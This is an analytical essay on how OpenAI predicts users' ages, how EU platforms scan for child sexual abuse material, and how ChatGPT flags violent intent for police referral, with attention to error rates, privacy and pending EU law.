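The evidence that adults are misclassified as minors is only anecdotal. TechRadar reports that "more than a few" paying adults found themselves in the teen setting, some of them during tests before the January launch. Several minded the extra step less than having to hand over personal details because a program had misclassified them. One called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies". These complaints show that the error happens but not how often, since adults who never run into a restriction have little reason to complain.

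OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any accuracy figures for age prediction. Its launch post has none, and its help page says only that the system "is not perfect". The company has begun to publish evaluations of how its models answer teenagers on sensitive subjects, but these don't measure whether it correctly identifies which users are teenagers. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky ask how well OpenAI detects teenagers who gave a false age or aren't logged in, which is still an open question.

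A rough calculation shows how much the missing figures matter. Common Sense Media says more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. The table assumes exactly a billion weekly users, of whom 100 million are minors, and a system that catches 88% of the minors. It gives the results for three possible false-positive rates, where a false positive is an adult classed as a teenager.

| False-positive rate | Adults in the teen setting | Share of flagged users who are minors |
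|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 91% |
| 5% | 45 million | 66% |
| 10% | 90 million | 49% |

Unlike flags for rare dangers, most of these flags could be correct even if the tool is fairly crude, because about one user in ten is a minor. But even in the best row, the tool would put about nine million adults in the teen setting. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which row is closest to the truth, or whether the system has improved since the Journal's report.

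Without published figures, outsiders can't judge whether the system misclassifies some groups of users more often than others. It might mistake night-shift workers, teachers who prepare lessons with ChatGPT, or adults who use simple English because it is their second language for minors. Outsiders also can't judge whether OpenAI chose a sensible threshold, because that requires knowing how many more adults the system misclassifies for each additional minor it identifies.

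OpenAI could produce much of this evidence without checking everyone. It could invite a random sample of users to verify their ages and then publish the error rates by age group and country. Counting only the adults who now go to Persona would be misleading, because they are the ones who noticed the restrictions, minded them and were willing to show their faces. The invited sample would also be biased, though less so, because people who lied about their age would be reluctant to take part.

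### Other companies' age checks

Google used behavioural age prediction on YouTube before OpenAI adopted it. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) says YouTube's system has mistaken "countless" adults for minors, and that these adults must prove their age to regain full access. The article does not say what share of adults are misclassified.

Anthropic limits its chatbot Claude to adults. In December 2025 it said its software flags users who say in a chat that they are under 18, and that it disables an account once it confirms that the user is a minor. It was also developing a classifier for subtler signs of age. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. Character.AI combines its own age model with outside services, including Persona.

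The consequences of a mistake differ widely between these approaches. An adult misjudged to be a minor gets a restricted service on ChatGPT and YouTube, but loses the product's main function on Character.AI. At Anthropic, an adult mistakenly confirmed as a minor would lose the whole account. Waiting for users to say that they are minors probably catches fewer of them than OpenAI's approach is meant to, but it also profiles adults less.

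### Whether teen safety should come first

Altman writes that OpenAI puts safety "ahead of privacy and freedom for teens". Adults may also lose some privacy, because OpenAI may ask for identity documents in some cases or countries. Altman calls this "a privacy compromise for adults" but considers it a worthy trade. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* credits the company with unusual candour about the conflict between safety, privacy and freedom.

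The case for this ranking is that a vulnerable teenager who gets the wrong answer about suicide may die, while an adult mistaken for a minor loses some features until they prove their age with a selfie. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Levy reports that Iowa alleges in its lawsuit that ChatGPT coached people to kill themselves. OpenAI says it has already built protections for children into the product. Whatever the courts decide, OpenAI can't apply protections only to minors unless it has some way to recognise them.

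Critics can accept all of that and still reject the trade-off, because it compares the worst outcome for a teenager with the mildest one for an adult and assumes that the system works. Adults certainly lose some privacy, but the benefit depends on finding teenagers who lied about their age, and in Common Sense Media's test the system found none. A measure that isn't reasonably effective also fails the legal test of necessity. Altman himself argues that conversations with AI deserve protection like that of talks with a doctor or lawyer, yet OpenAI now uses the topics of those conversations to classify users.

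A defender of OpenAI can argue that a system which misses many teenagers may still protect millions of others, and that the missed ones are no worse off than they would be without it. But they may be worse off if their parents expect ChatGPT to recognise them and so supervise them less. The defender can also argue that estimating age from the general topics of conversations adds an inference about the user but no new recording, because OpenAI already has to process the conversations to reply to them.

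Many child-safety advocates would demand more proof of age from adults. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to treat everyone who hasn't proved they are an adult as a minor. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* argues that chatbots urgently need age checks that work at scale, whether by traditional verification or by prediction. Requiring proof would make behavioural profiling unnecessary, but hundreds of millions of adults would have to choose between a document or face check and the teen version. Privacy advocates who object to prediction need to say whether they would prefer that or the same protections for everyone with no age check.

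Altman's ranking justifies the cautious default fairly well, since the restrictions are mild and an adult can have them lifted. It gives much less support to the method OpenAI chose for lifting them. An age token would also correct the mistake of treating an adult as a minor, without giving Persona a selfie or OpenAI a date of birth, and it would protect teenagers just as well as long as they couldn't borrow one.

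## Scanning private messages and files for child sexual abuse material

OpenAI infers a user's age partly from the topics they discuss. Scanners for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) go further into private content, because they process every photo and video that passes through a service, and some also analyse the text. The draft guidelines on the AI Act do not class these scanners as high-risk. In the EU, the main legal obstacle to scanning messages is the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. Since 2021, a temporary exemption has let messaging and email services scan voluntarily, except for several months in 2026. Companies that use the exemption must report their error figures every year. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects the figures for 2023 and 2024 from Google, LinkedIn,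 Meta, Microsoft and the French social app Yubo.

### Matching copies of known images

Most scanning looks for copies of images already confirmed as CSAM. The software computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, from each picture and compares it with a list of hashes of confirmed images. Nobody can recreate a picture from its hash, so a company can hold the list without holding the images. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it can match only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes very little when someone crops, resizes or filters the picture, so it can also match altered copies, but two unrelated pictures occasionally have similar perceptual hashes.

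False matches are rare. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool, has an estimated false-positive rate of at most 1 in 50 billion. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024. At that rate and yearly volume, there would be about one false match every five years.

That estimate comes from testing, and results in operation are worse. Google's reviewers didn't confirm 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash matching flagged in 2024, or 18 of the 1,576 it flagged in 2023. A list can contain an image that doesn't belong there, and a company can set its tool to accept looser matches. Software can also malfunction, as it did when Discord banned thousands of people over chessboards and Minecraft screenshots.

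Hash matching also can't find new material, so it misses children whose abuse began recently and whose images aren't yet on any list. Romania told the European Commission that it had identified no Romanian victims because most of the material was already known internationally. Removing old copies still helps the people in them, since each further viewing adds to the harm.

### Finding new images and grooming

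To find new images, companies use classifiers, which are programs trained on labelled examples to score each picture. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation that supplies this software, says its classifier can reach a precision of 99%. The European Commission says this means a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but that doesn't follow, because precision also depends on the proportion of scanned images that are abuse material, which is very low in ordinary traffic.

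In 2024 Microsoft identified about 26,000 items as CSAM among the 9.6 billion it processed, or roughly one in 370,000. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 9.6 million of those items. Even if it caught all 26,000 real ones, fewer than 0.3% of its flags would be correct. Microsoft reported no classifier for new images, so its count probably leaves out most new CSAM. If the true number were ten times as high, still fewer than 3% of the flags would be correct. A company can increase the share of correct flags by raising the classifier's threshold or running it only on accounts already under suspicion.

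Grooming means winning a child's trust to abuse them sexually. Software that looks for it rates a conversation on a series of characteristics and combines the ratings into a probability. If the probability is high enough, a human moderator reads the conversation. This technique could stop abuse before the child has sent a picture, which image scanning can't do. It is also the most intrusive of the three techniques, since it analyses what people write to each other. Affectionate messages between two teenagers or from a relative may share many characteristics with grooming.

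Yubo was the only one of the five companies to report detecting grooming. Its moderators took no action on 20% of automatic flags in 2023 and 13% in 2024. The 2024 result, which Yubo describes as 87% accuracy, is actually precision (the share of flags that moderators acted on) and does not measure how many cases the software missed. Many of Yubo's users are young people who want to meet strangers, so grooming is presumably more common there than on an email service, where a larger share of the same software's flags would be wrong.

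The Czech Pirate Party's *Letter to Brunner*, addressed to the EU's home affairs commissioner, argues that detection of new images and grooming has not been proven effective, and objects that companies don't break down their data by technique. The second complaint is justified, because the exemption's reporting rules call for each technology's errors separately and all five companies supplied only combined figures.

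### What the companies count as an error

The error ratios in the European Commission's report look like one measure but are several.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Hash matches that reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored after an appeal, out of all items it acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Account restrictions reversed, out of those appealed |
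| Microsoft | – | – | Nothing, for lack of data |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flags for new CSAM or grooming on which moderators took no action |

Meta's ratio is low partly because it includes only mistakes that a user appealed and Meta conceded. In 2024, EU users appealed decisions on about 76,900 items, and Meta restored around 1,800. Everyone who didn't appeal counts as correctly flagged, including people who gave up or were afraid to draw attention to such an accusation. LinkedIn's 0% is even less informative, because LinkedIn found only three images in two years and based the ratio on zero appeals.

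Google's and Yubo's ratios are more informative because a person checked the flags. They still can't be compared with each other, since Google's covers only the matching of known images and Yubo's covers only the two harder tasks.

### People wrongly accused

The best-known case, which The New York Times reported in August 2022, involved a Californian father called Mark. Google's scanner flagged medical photos of his son, and the police cleared him. He had just taken the photos, so they can't have been on a list of known images, and a classifier must have flagged them. The classifier correctly detected a naked child, but the photos were innocent because a doctor had asked for them. That request isn't visible in the photos, so a Google reviewer who sees only the photos can easily mistake them for abuse too. Google could have looked at the rest of the evidence once the police had finished their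 investigation.

Since 2025 the complaints have mostly been about Meta. That summer, more than 100 people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them, some for supposedly breaking Instagram's rules on child sexual exploitation. They described losing years of photographs or income from business pages, and the distress of being accused of such a crime. Meta restored several accounts after the BBC contacted its press office, but did not accept that there was a wider problem. These complaints can't be used to estimate an error rate, because they came from people who chose to contact the BBC. The restored accounts show, however, that Meta's appeals process had failed to correct some clear mistakes.

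The police can make the same kind of error. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography because of two legal YouTube videos. The police had evidently not watched the videos, and the BKA admitted the mistake only after the news site netzpolitik.org asked about it.

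### What the German police figures measure

American companies must report any CSAM they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to police forces around the world. Germany received 205,728 of these reports in 2024. The BKA judged that nearly half were not relevant under German criminal law.

This share differs from the scanners' false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that they flag. Calculating that rate requires a count of the harmless items that the scanners passed over, which the police never see. Campaigners against scanning often confuse the two. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, cites the German police and a former EU commissioner for an "actual error rate" of 50–75%. Suppose that companies scanned 10 billion harmless messages (an invented figure) to produce Germany's reports,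 and that 100,000 of the reports were irrelevant. Even if every irrelevant report were a scanner's mistake, the false-positive rate would be 0.001%.

The share is closer to a measure of precision, but it isn't quite that either:

- A scanner can match an image correctly and the report can still be irrelevant, because the law differs between countries. Sweden also told the European Commission that not every report it receives concerns a crime under Swedish law.
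- Companies also report what users have complained about, so some of the reports don't come from a scanner at all.
- Several reports can concern the same user, so a share of reports isn't a share of people.

The figure is still serious, because it means that in one year companies sent the German police around 100,000 reports about things that weren't crimes in Germany, many with private pictures or messages attached. Someone also had to read them. In 2023, Sweden needed a national operation to deal with a backlog of NCMEC reports, some of which had been waiting since 2018. A report about a child in danger may sit in such a backlog along with the irrelevant ones.

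### Reports from AI services

AI companies now add to the number of reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. That is 69% more than the 75,027 reports the company made in the first half of 2025. The number of people reported may be lower than the number of reports. OpenAI says it may report the same user or item more than once, and that the total includes follow-up reports on the most serious cases. The rise could reflect more abuse, more users or better detection, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

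AI-generated images also make hash lists less useful. The lists work because offenders repeatedly share the same pictures, but a newly generated image isn't on any list, so companies have to rely more on classifiers. According to the European Commission, NCMEC received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 the year before. Investigators often can't tell whether such an image shows a real child, so searching for children who don't exist can take time away from finding real victims.

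### How many children the reports help to find

Child-protection bodies defend scanning on the grounds that it finds victims. The European Commission says that EU countries identified thousands of victims in the period it studied, and that companies removed millions of images and videos from circulation. It concludes that voluntary reporting appears to contribute significantly to protecting many children.

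The national figures for identified children are hard to interpret. They total 22,473 for 2024, but 19,344 of these are from Germany, which counted all victims of sexual abuse known to the police, even in cases with no connection to the internet. Finland counted 1,045 children in cases of online abuse. Austria counted only children it had identified from NCMEC reports and found six, in a year when it received 18,276 reports. Austria's figure isn't a fair measure of the benefit either, since many of the children in the pictures live in other countries. Conviction figures have the same problem. Sweden, one of only two countries to count just the convictions that resulted from NCMEC reports, had 95 in 2023 and 14 in 2024, but some of the 2024 cases were probably still open.

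Even the number of reports is uncertain. NCMEC listed 79,174 reports concerning Poland in 2024, while Poland recorded 9,293.

The Commission therefore admits that the data are "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the exemption is proportionate, but adds that there are no indications that it isn't. The lack of such indications is weak support for scanning, because missing data can't show much either way. The companies did not report whether they scanned in the least intrusive way, or whether they had assessed the effect on data protection beforehand. Without that information, nobody can judge whether a milder measure would have worked as well, which is part of the proportionality test.

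The Commission also refuses to set a minimum number of rescued children that would justify the scanning, given what abuse does to a child. That is reasonable when weighing the final benefit against the intrusion, but numbers are still needed to establish whether scanning everyone finds children whom a more targeted search would miss.

### Scanning on the phone and end-to-end encryption

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys to a message. The company that carries it sees only scrambled data, so a scanner on its servers cannot compare the content with a list of known CSAM. Reports concerning the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes the worldwide fall in reports partly to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped looking for CSAM.

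Client-side scanning is meant to get around this. The app checks a picture on the user's own phone before encrypting it, and reports a match to the company or the authorities. The encryption stays as strong as before, but end-to-end encryption is meant to ensure that nobody except the recipient learns anything about a message. With client-side scanning, that is true only of messages the scanner doesn't flag.

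Apple came closest to introducing scanning on users' devices on a large scale. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of hashes before uploading them to iCloud, and that Apple staff would look at an account only after about 30 matches. Within weeks, researchers extracted the hashing program from Apple's software and constructed pairs of different pictures with the same hash. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

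*Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021), a paper by prominent cryptographers and security researchers, sets out the general objections. Anyone can study a scanner that runs on the phone, so offenders can learn to alter pictures until it misses them, and a malicious person can send someone an innocent-looking picture that triggers it. Users can't check what is on the list because it consists of hashes. A government could therefore have other material added, such as a banned political leaflet, and the phone would search for that too.

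In 2022, however, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then senior technical staff at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that client-side scanning could be made safe in many situations, for example if several child-protection groups in different countries had to agree on the list of material to detect. That would make secret additions much harder. It wouldn't protect users from a law that openly extends the list, or reduce the errors of the classifiers that would have to run on the phone to find new images or grooming.

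The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor made similar objections to the European Commission's 2022 proposal for a permanent law. In a joint opinion that year, they warned that the proposal could lead to indiscriminate scanning of almost all electronic communications. They were most critical of searching for new images and grooming, because of the error rates and intrusiveness, and wanted grooming detection removed from the proposal.

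In February 2024, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Podchasov v. Russia* that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages violates the right to private life. Russia's security service had ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six users whom it suspected of terrorism. Telegram said that it couldn't do this without creating a weakness that affected everyone. The court accepted this argument and found the duty disproportionate because it risks forcing companies to weaken encryption for all users.

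Russia had left the Council of Europe by then, but the convention that the court interpreted binds every EU country. Opponents of client-side scanning rely on the ruling because such a scanner would also affect every user to catch a few suspects. Defenders can answer that the case concerned decryption, and that a scanner that reports only matches with known images reveals far less than a key that opens whole conversations. The court hasn't decided a case on client-side scanning, so how far the ruling extends is uncertain.

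### The exemption's lapse and revival

The EU's temporary exemption expired on 3 April 2026, after an attempt to extend it failed in March, as Il Sole 24 Ore reports. *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, from the EPP Group, the largest group in the European Parliament, says that the law then barred platforms from voluntarily flagging CSAM, leaving an "unprecedented" blind spot.

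The evidence for a blind spot is mixed. The BKA was still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month in June, and Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, concludes that the lapse had changed nothing. That conclusion is too strong if it rests on that figure alone, because Germany received about 17,000 reports a month in 2024. At most, one could have expected a moderate fall, because only 36% of NCMEC's reports concerning the EU in 2024 came from chat, messaging or email services. The exemption doesn't cover public social media posts or files in cloud storage, so companies could keep scanning those after it lapsed.

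Parliament revived the exemption on 9 July, through a procedure that the digital-rights site netzpolitik.org calls a trick. Member states approved the new version on 23 July. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that Hungary voted against it and Belgium abstained. The exemption runs until 3 April 2028, according to the CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*.

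Parliament's one important change was to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) gives WhatsApp and Signal as examples of excluded apps. France voted for the text but objected to the exclusion. It called the wording very broad and said the EU should have waited for the technical plan that an expert group was due to propose in November.

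### The permanent regulation

The permanent law has been under discussion since May 2022. The European Commission's original draft would have allowed authorities to order companies to scan, including on encrypted services, which in practice meant client-side scanning. Parliament rejected this in 2023. The Council, which represents the member states, did not agree on its own position until November 2025, and then dropped mandatory scanning from the text, according to EuroISPA (2025), an association of internet providers. Neither side now wants end-to-end encrypted messages to be scanned, so the dispute is about all other private communications.

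Rudl (2026) explains in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that the Council opposes compulsory scanning and wants to make voluntary scanning permanent, while Parliament wants to keep compulsory orders but limit them narrowly. Rudl reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that by late November, Parliament's negotiators were insisting that any search should target individual users, have a judge's approval and look only for known material.

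Of the two schemes, the voluntary one intrudes more on privacy, because a company that volunteers can scan everyone. Euronews (2025) reported that Breyer called the Council's text a "Trojan Horse" for this reason. The Council is concerned that companies would detect fewer images if they could search only the messages of people already under suspicion. This is very likely true, because hash matching finds offenders whom nobody suspected, and a judge can't authorise a search of someone the police don't know about.

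Limiting the search to known images would remove the two techniques with the highest error rates. But they are also the only two that can detect ongoing abuse, so the children who would lose most are those whom no one has found yet. The Commission's evaluation couldn't establish how many of these children there are.

The Irish presidency of the Council proposed a compromise in September. Companies would submit "search plans" describing their technology and safeguards against errors, and would target specific parts of a service or, if possible, individual users. The German negotiators weren't sure what a search plan was, and Germany rejected the idea before the meeting on 29 September. That meeting produced agreement only on the tasks of a new EU Centre on child sexual abuse, which is itself to search publicly accessible content for both known and new material.

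The Irish presidency hopes to finish the negotiations on 8 December. A leaked German document from November says that positions had "clearly hardened" and that the presidency was thinking of bypassing the negotiators and approaching the leaders of Parliament's political groups. The presidency denies having contacted the leaders. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, argues that Parliament can't give way because the courts would strike down any text that permits mass surveillance. If the talks fail, the temporary exemption still allows voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages until April 2028.

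## ChatGPT's detection of violent intent and reports to police

OpenAI searches ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user may attack someone. This is much harder than matching a known abuse image, which requires no understanding of the sender, because a future killer, a crime novelist and a man whose girlfriend has just left him can all type the same sentence. If OpenAI's staff judge the danger serious enough, they make a referral, meaning the company reports the user to the police on its own initiative.

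American companies must report the CSAM they find, but according to AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026), chatbot companies have no clear legal duty to report planned violence. Because OpenAI reports planned violence voluntarily, its detection system would also fall outside the law-enforcement entries of the EU AI Act, at least under the European Commission's draft.

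### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, a shooter carried out a massacre in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, with victims at a school. About eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account without telling the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's account in a 26 February letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

In June 2025 an automated system flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers, who found that the user had broken OpenAI's rules and closed the account. They didn't see "credible and imminent planning", which was the test at the time for referring a case to police, so OpenAI took no further action.

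The shooter also used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it didn't detect this account. The company found it only after the shooter's name became public, and then shared it with the police. O'Leary doesn't say when the shooter opened the account or whether any of its conversations were flagged.

The software had therefore worked as intended on the first account, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't have changed the outcome, which depended on the threshold that the human reviewers applied. The ban also did little to reduce the danger. A ban stops someone from using ChatGPT to prepare an attack, but OpenAI can then no longer see what that person is thinking about unless it links them to a new account.

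O'Leary doesn't describe the conversations, so readers can't judge from her letter whether the reviewers were careless. Reviewers see many alarming accounts whose owners never hurt anyone, and in June 2025 they couldn't know that this user would. A referral might not have prevented the shooting, since the police would still have needed grounds to act and an effective way to intervene. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless apologised to the town in April 2026. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes him as "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

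### From flag to referral

A few days after the apology, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) set out how the company handles such cases:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, analyse what users write and how they behave.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged conversation in context, along with surrounding conversations and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case.
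3. Investigators look more closely at the escalated cases and assess the risk with structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to contest a referral to the police. Such an appeal would usually come too late to stop a police visit.

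Reading messages in context should reduce errors, because a reviewer who has seen the rest of a film script is less likely to mistake a threat in it for a real one. OpenAI also says that some warning signs only become visible over a long conversation or across several. To find those, it has to analyse a user's history as well as single messages, so improving accuracy in this way reduces the user's privacy.

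OpenAI has changed the test in the fourth step. In June 2025, reviewers looked for planning. Under the newer criteria, a user no longer has to mention a target, means and timing. The criteria still use the words "imminent" and "credible", but now to describe a risk, and a reviewer has to judge how likely people are to act when they haven't said whom they would attack, how or when.

O'Leary says that OpenAI would refer the banned account if the company discovered it today, so the change probably catches more people like the shooter. It also makes the outcome depend more on who reviews the case, because reviewers will usually agree on whether a user has named a weapon and a date but can easily disagree about whether a person seems dangerous.

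O'Leary writes that OpenAI began refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", which suggests that it started before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in use by then, OpenAI evidently hadn't applied them to the accounts it had banned under the old ones. Reviewing those accounts again would have taken much less work than monitoring every new conversation, and it might have led OpenAI to report the shooter's account to the police in time.

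According to AI Law Wiki, The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026 that OpenAI employees had raised alarms about violent conversations that the company hadn't reported.

OpenAI has since added measures that don't involve the police. The Next Web's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026) describes a 30 October post announcing that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such endings. ChatGPT will also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. This last rule doesn't depend on a prediction about the individual user, so no one can be falsely accused under it, but it does inconvenience historians and journalists.

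### What 200 referrals can't show

In the same post, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so if the total was close to 200, OpenAI made at most about one referral for every five million weekly users.

OpenAI now seems to volunteer information about violent users more often than governments request users' conversations. In the first half of 2026, it received 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different periods and one request can cover several people.

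*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not disclose the countries and agencies involved, the number of arrests or charges, the split between threats to particular people and broader plots, or the total for any earlier quarter. Without an earlier total, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the looser test has increased referrals.

The total also can't be used to judge how accurate the decisions were. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI referred 200 people, of whom 150 were dangerous, and missed 50 other dangerous users. Its precision and sensitivity would both be 75%. If only 20 of the 200 were dangerous and it missed 180 others, both figures would fall to 10%, but OpenAI would still report 200 referrals. Because dangerous users are so rare, even a careful system could be closer to the second case than to the first.

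Other figures would say more:

| Figure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Accounts flagged, read by staff, banned, escalated and referred | How many people's conversations staff read for each referral |
| What the police did after each referral, from no action to a conviction | Precision, roughly |
| A second review by outside experts of a random sample of dismissed flags and of bans without a referral | How often reviewers overlook a danger |
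| Known attackers who had used ChatGPT, and how many of them OpenAI had flagged or referred | Missed cases |
| Time from the first alarming message to the referral | Whether warnings arrive early enough to be useful |
| Bans reversed on appeal, and complaints from people the police had visited | Harm to innocent users |
| All of these by country and language | Whether the system misreads some groups more than others |

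Police outcomes are only a rough guide to precision, the share of reports that identify a real threat. If officers visit someone and no attack follows, the record doesn't show whether they prevented one or frightened a harmless person. Missed cases are easier to count because investigators can check after an attack whether the attacker had used a chatbot, though they will miss attackers who used an account under another name.

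OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. It will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo points out that the company hasn't committed to any particular figures. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that the October post gives no count of banned accounts, paused accounts or chats that ChatGPT ended. OpenAI says in the post that it is still working on how to recognise warning signs reliably, which makes error figures more important because the company is already acting on those signs.

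### Two referrals that led to arrests

In a Florida case, a referral worked much as OpenAI would want. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst began telling ChatGPT about a break-up. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays a USA Today report, his messages moved on to rape, murder and suicide, and he promised to kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month. 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026) reports that he also wrote of waiting for her in a gym car park and shooting her if she rejected him.

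OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages, and an officer who read them considered them rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. The police then checked on the woman. She had been too afraid to end the relationship in person and had kept screenshots of the harassing and threatening messages he sent her afterward. In August, he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and was sentenced to eight years' probation and no prison time.

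It is uncertain whether he would have killed her. He told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer says he owned none. The referral was still clearly justified, because it led the police to a woman he really was stalking. It was less clearly prompt. He began these conversations in March and the sheriff's office received them in May, but it isn't known how much of that time passed before OpenAI told the FBI.

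Rijo describes a second case, the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who had allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

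OpenAI linked to a report on this arrest as evidence that its referrals are disrupting violent plots, although no court had convicted the man in the events the report describes. Its other example is a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, probably the Florida one. If so, OpenAI must have made both referrals before the third quarter, the quarter in question, because the Florida police made their arrest in May and 54 days before 13 August is 20 June.

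In both cases the police reportedly received only what the user had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The Brazilian man's lawyer objects to this, with good reason. A reply such as "Here is the next chapter" would show that the user was writing a story, and other replies might show that the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because families are suing it over what ChatGPT allegedly said to violent users. Sending the whole conversation would not further intrude on anyone else's privacy and would give investigators a much better chance of spotting a mistake.

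A wrongful referral is much less likely to become known than a successful one. A prosecution leaves a court record, but someone whom police question and clear may never learn that OpenAI reported them, and may not want to tell a journalist. The closest well-documented cases involve other tools. Police arrested a Tennessee girl over a joke that Gaggle had flagged, and investigated a father over medical photos that Google had reported.

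### Self-harm, parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI has treated suicide differently from violence towards others. Under the policy it described in 2025, ChatGPT should acknowledge the feelings of users who want to hurt themselves and steer them towards help, while staff review threats to others and may report them, as Gizmodo explains. OpenAI said then that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. In the referral test it published in April 2026, OpenAI still mentions only harm to others.

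Altman made an exception for teenagers in September 2025. He wrote that if a user under 18 was thinking about suicide, OpenAI would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent.

There are good reasons for the general rule. The person in danger is also the person whose privacy is at stake, and a police visit can frighten someone in a crisis or make the situation worse. But showing a phone number does little for someone who has already decided not to call it. Alerting people who know the user is a compromise between involving the police and only showing a number.

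Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert if both the automated system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. OpenAI sends the alert by email, text message or push notification, and includes only what parents need to keep the teenager safe. Parents can't read the conversations. Since July 2026, they have also received an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. In August the company planned to add alerts about eating disorders, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

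These alerts don't reach the parents of teenagers who have never linked an account. They can also reach a parent who is the cause of the distress or who reacts badly to the reason for it, as reportedly happened after the Gaggle alert in Durham. Withholding the conversation from parents reduces that danger, but the alert still prompts questions the teenager may not be ready to answer.

OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it would soon let adult users choose a trusted contact, who would be notified if the user might need support. This is the least intrusive of the alerts, because users agree to it beforehand and decide who will be told. It can't help people who have nobody to name, who are probably at higher risk than most.

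### How low the threshold should be

The simplest argument for more referrals to police is that OpenAI knew enough about the Tumbler Ridge shooter to close the account, and therefore enough to warn someone. Families of the victims have sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit in the deaths and injuries. Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting two weeks after the shooting. At their request, the company agreed to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. It also promised to review the thresholds of its automated systems periodically.

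Supporters can add that confidentiality already has limits elsewhere. In many American states, a therapist who hears a serious threat against an identifiable person has a duty to act on it. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask another question before deciding, while a reviewer at OpenAI reads a stranger's messages. A therapist's duty also usually depends on an identifiable victim, which is one of the requirements OpenAI has dropped.

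Civil-liberties groups worry that the extra referrals would harm people who pose no threat. People use ChatGPT to write thrillers, vent about a boss and ask about massacres in the news, and OpenAI acknowledges that talk of violence can be fictional, historical or political. A lower threshold would flag more of these people, and each of them may face armed police who expect to meet a killer, as a student in Maryland did over a crisp packet.

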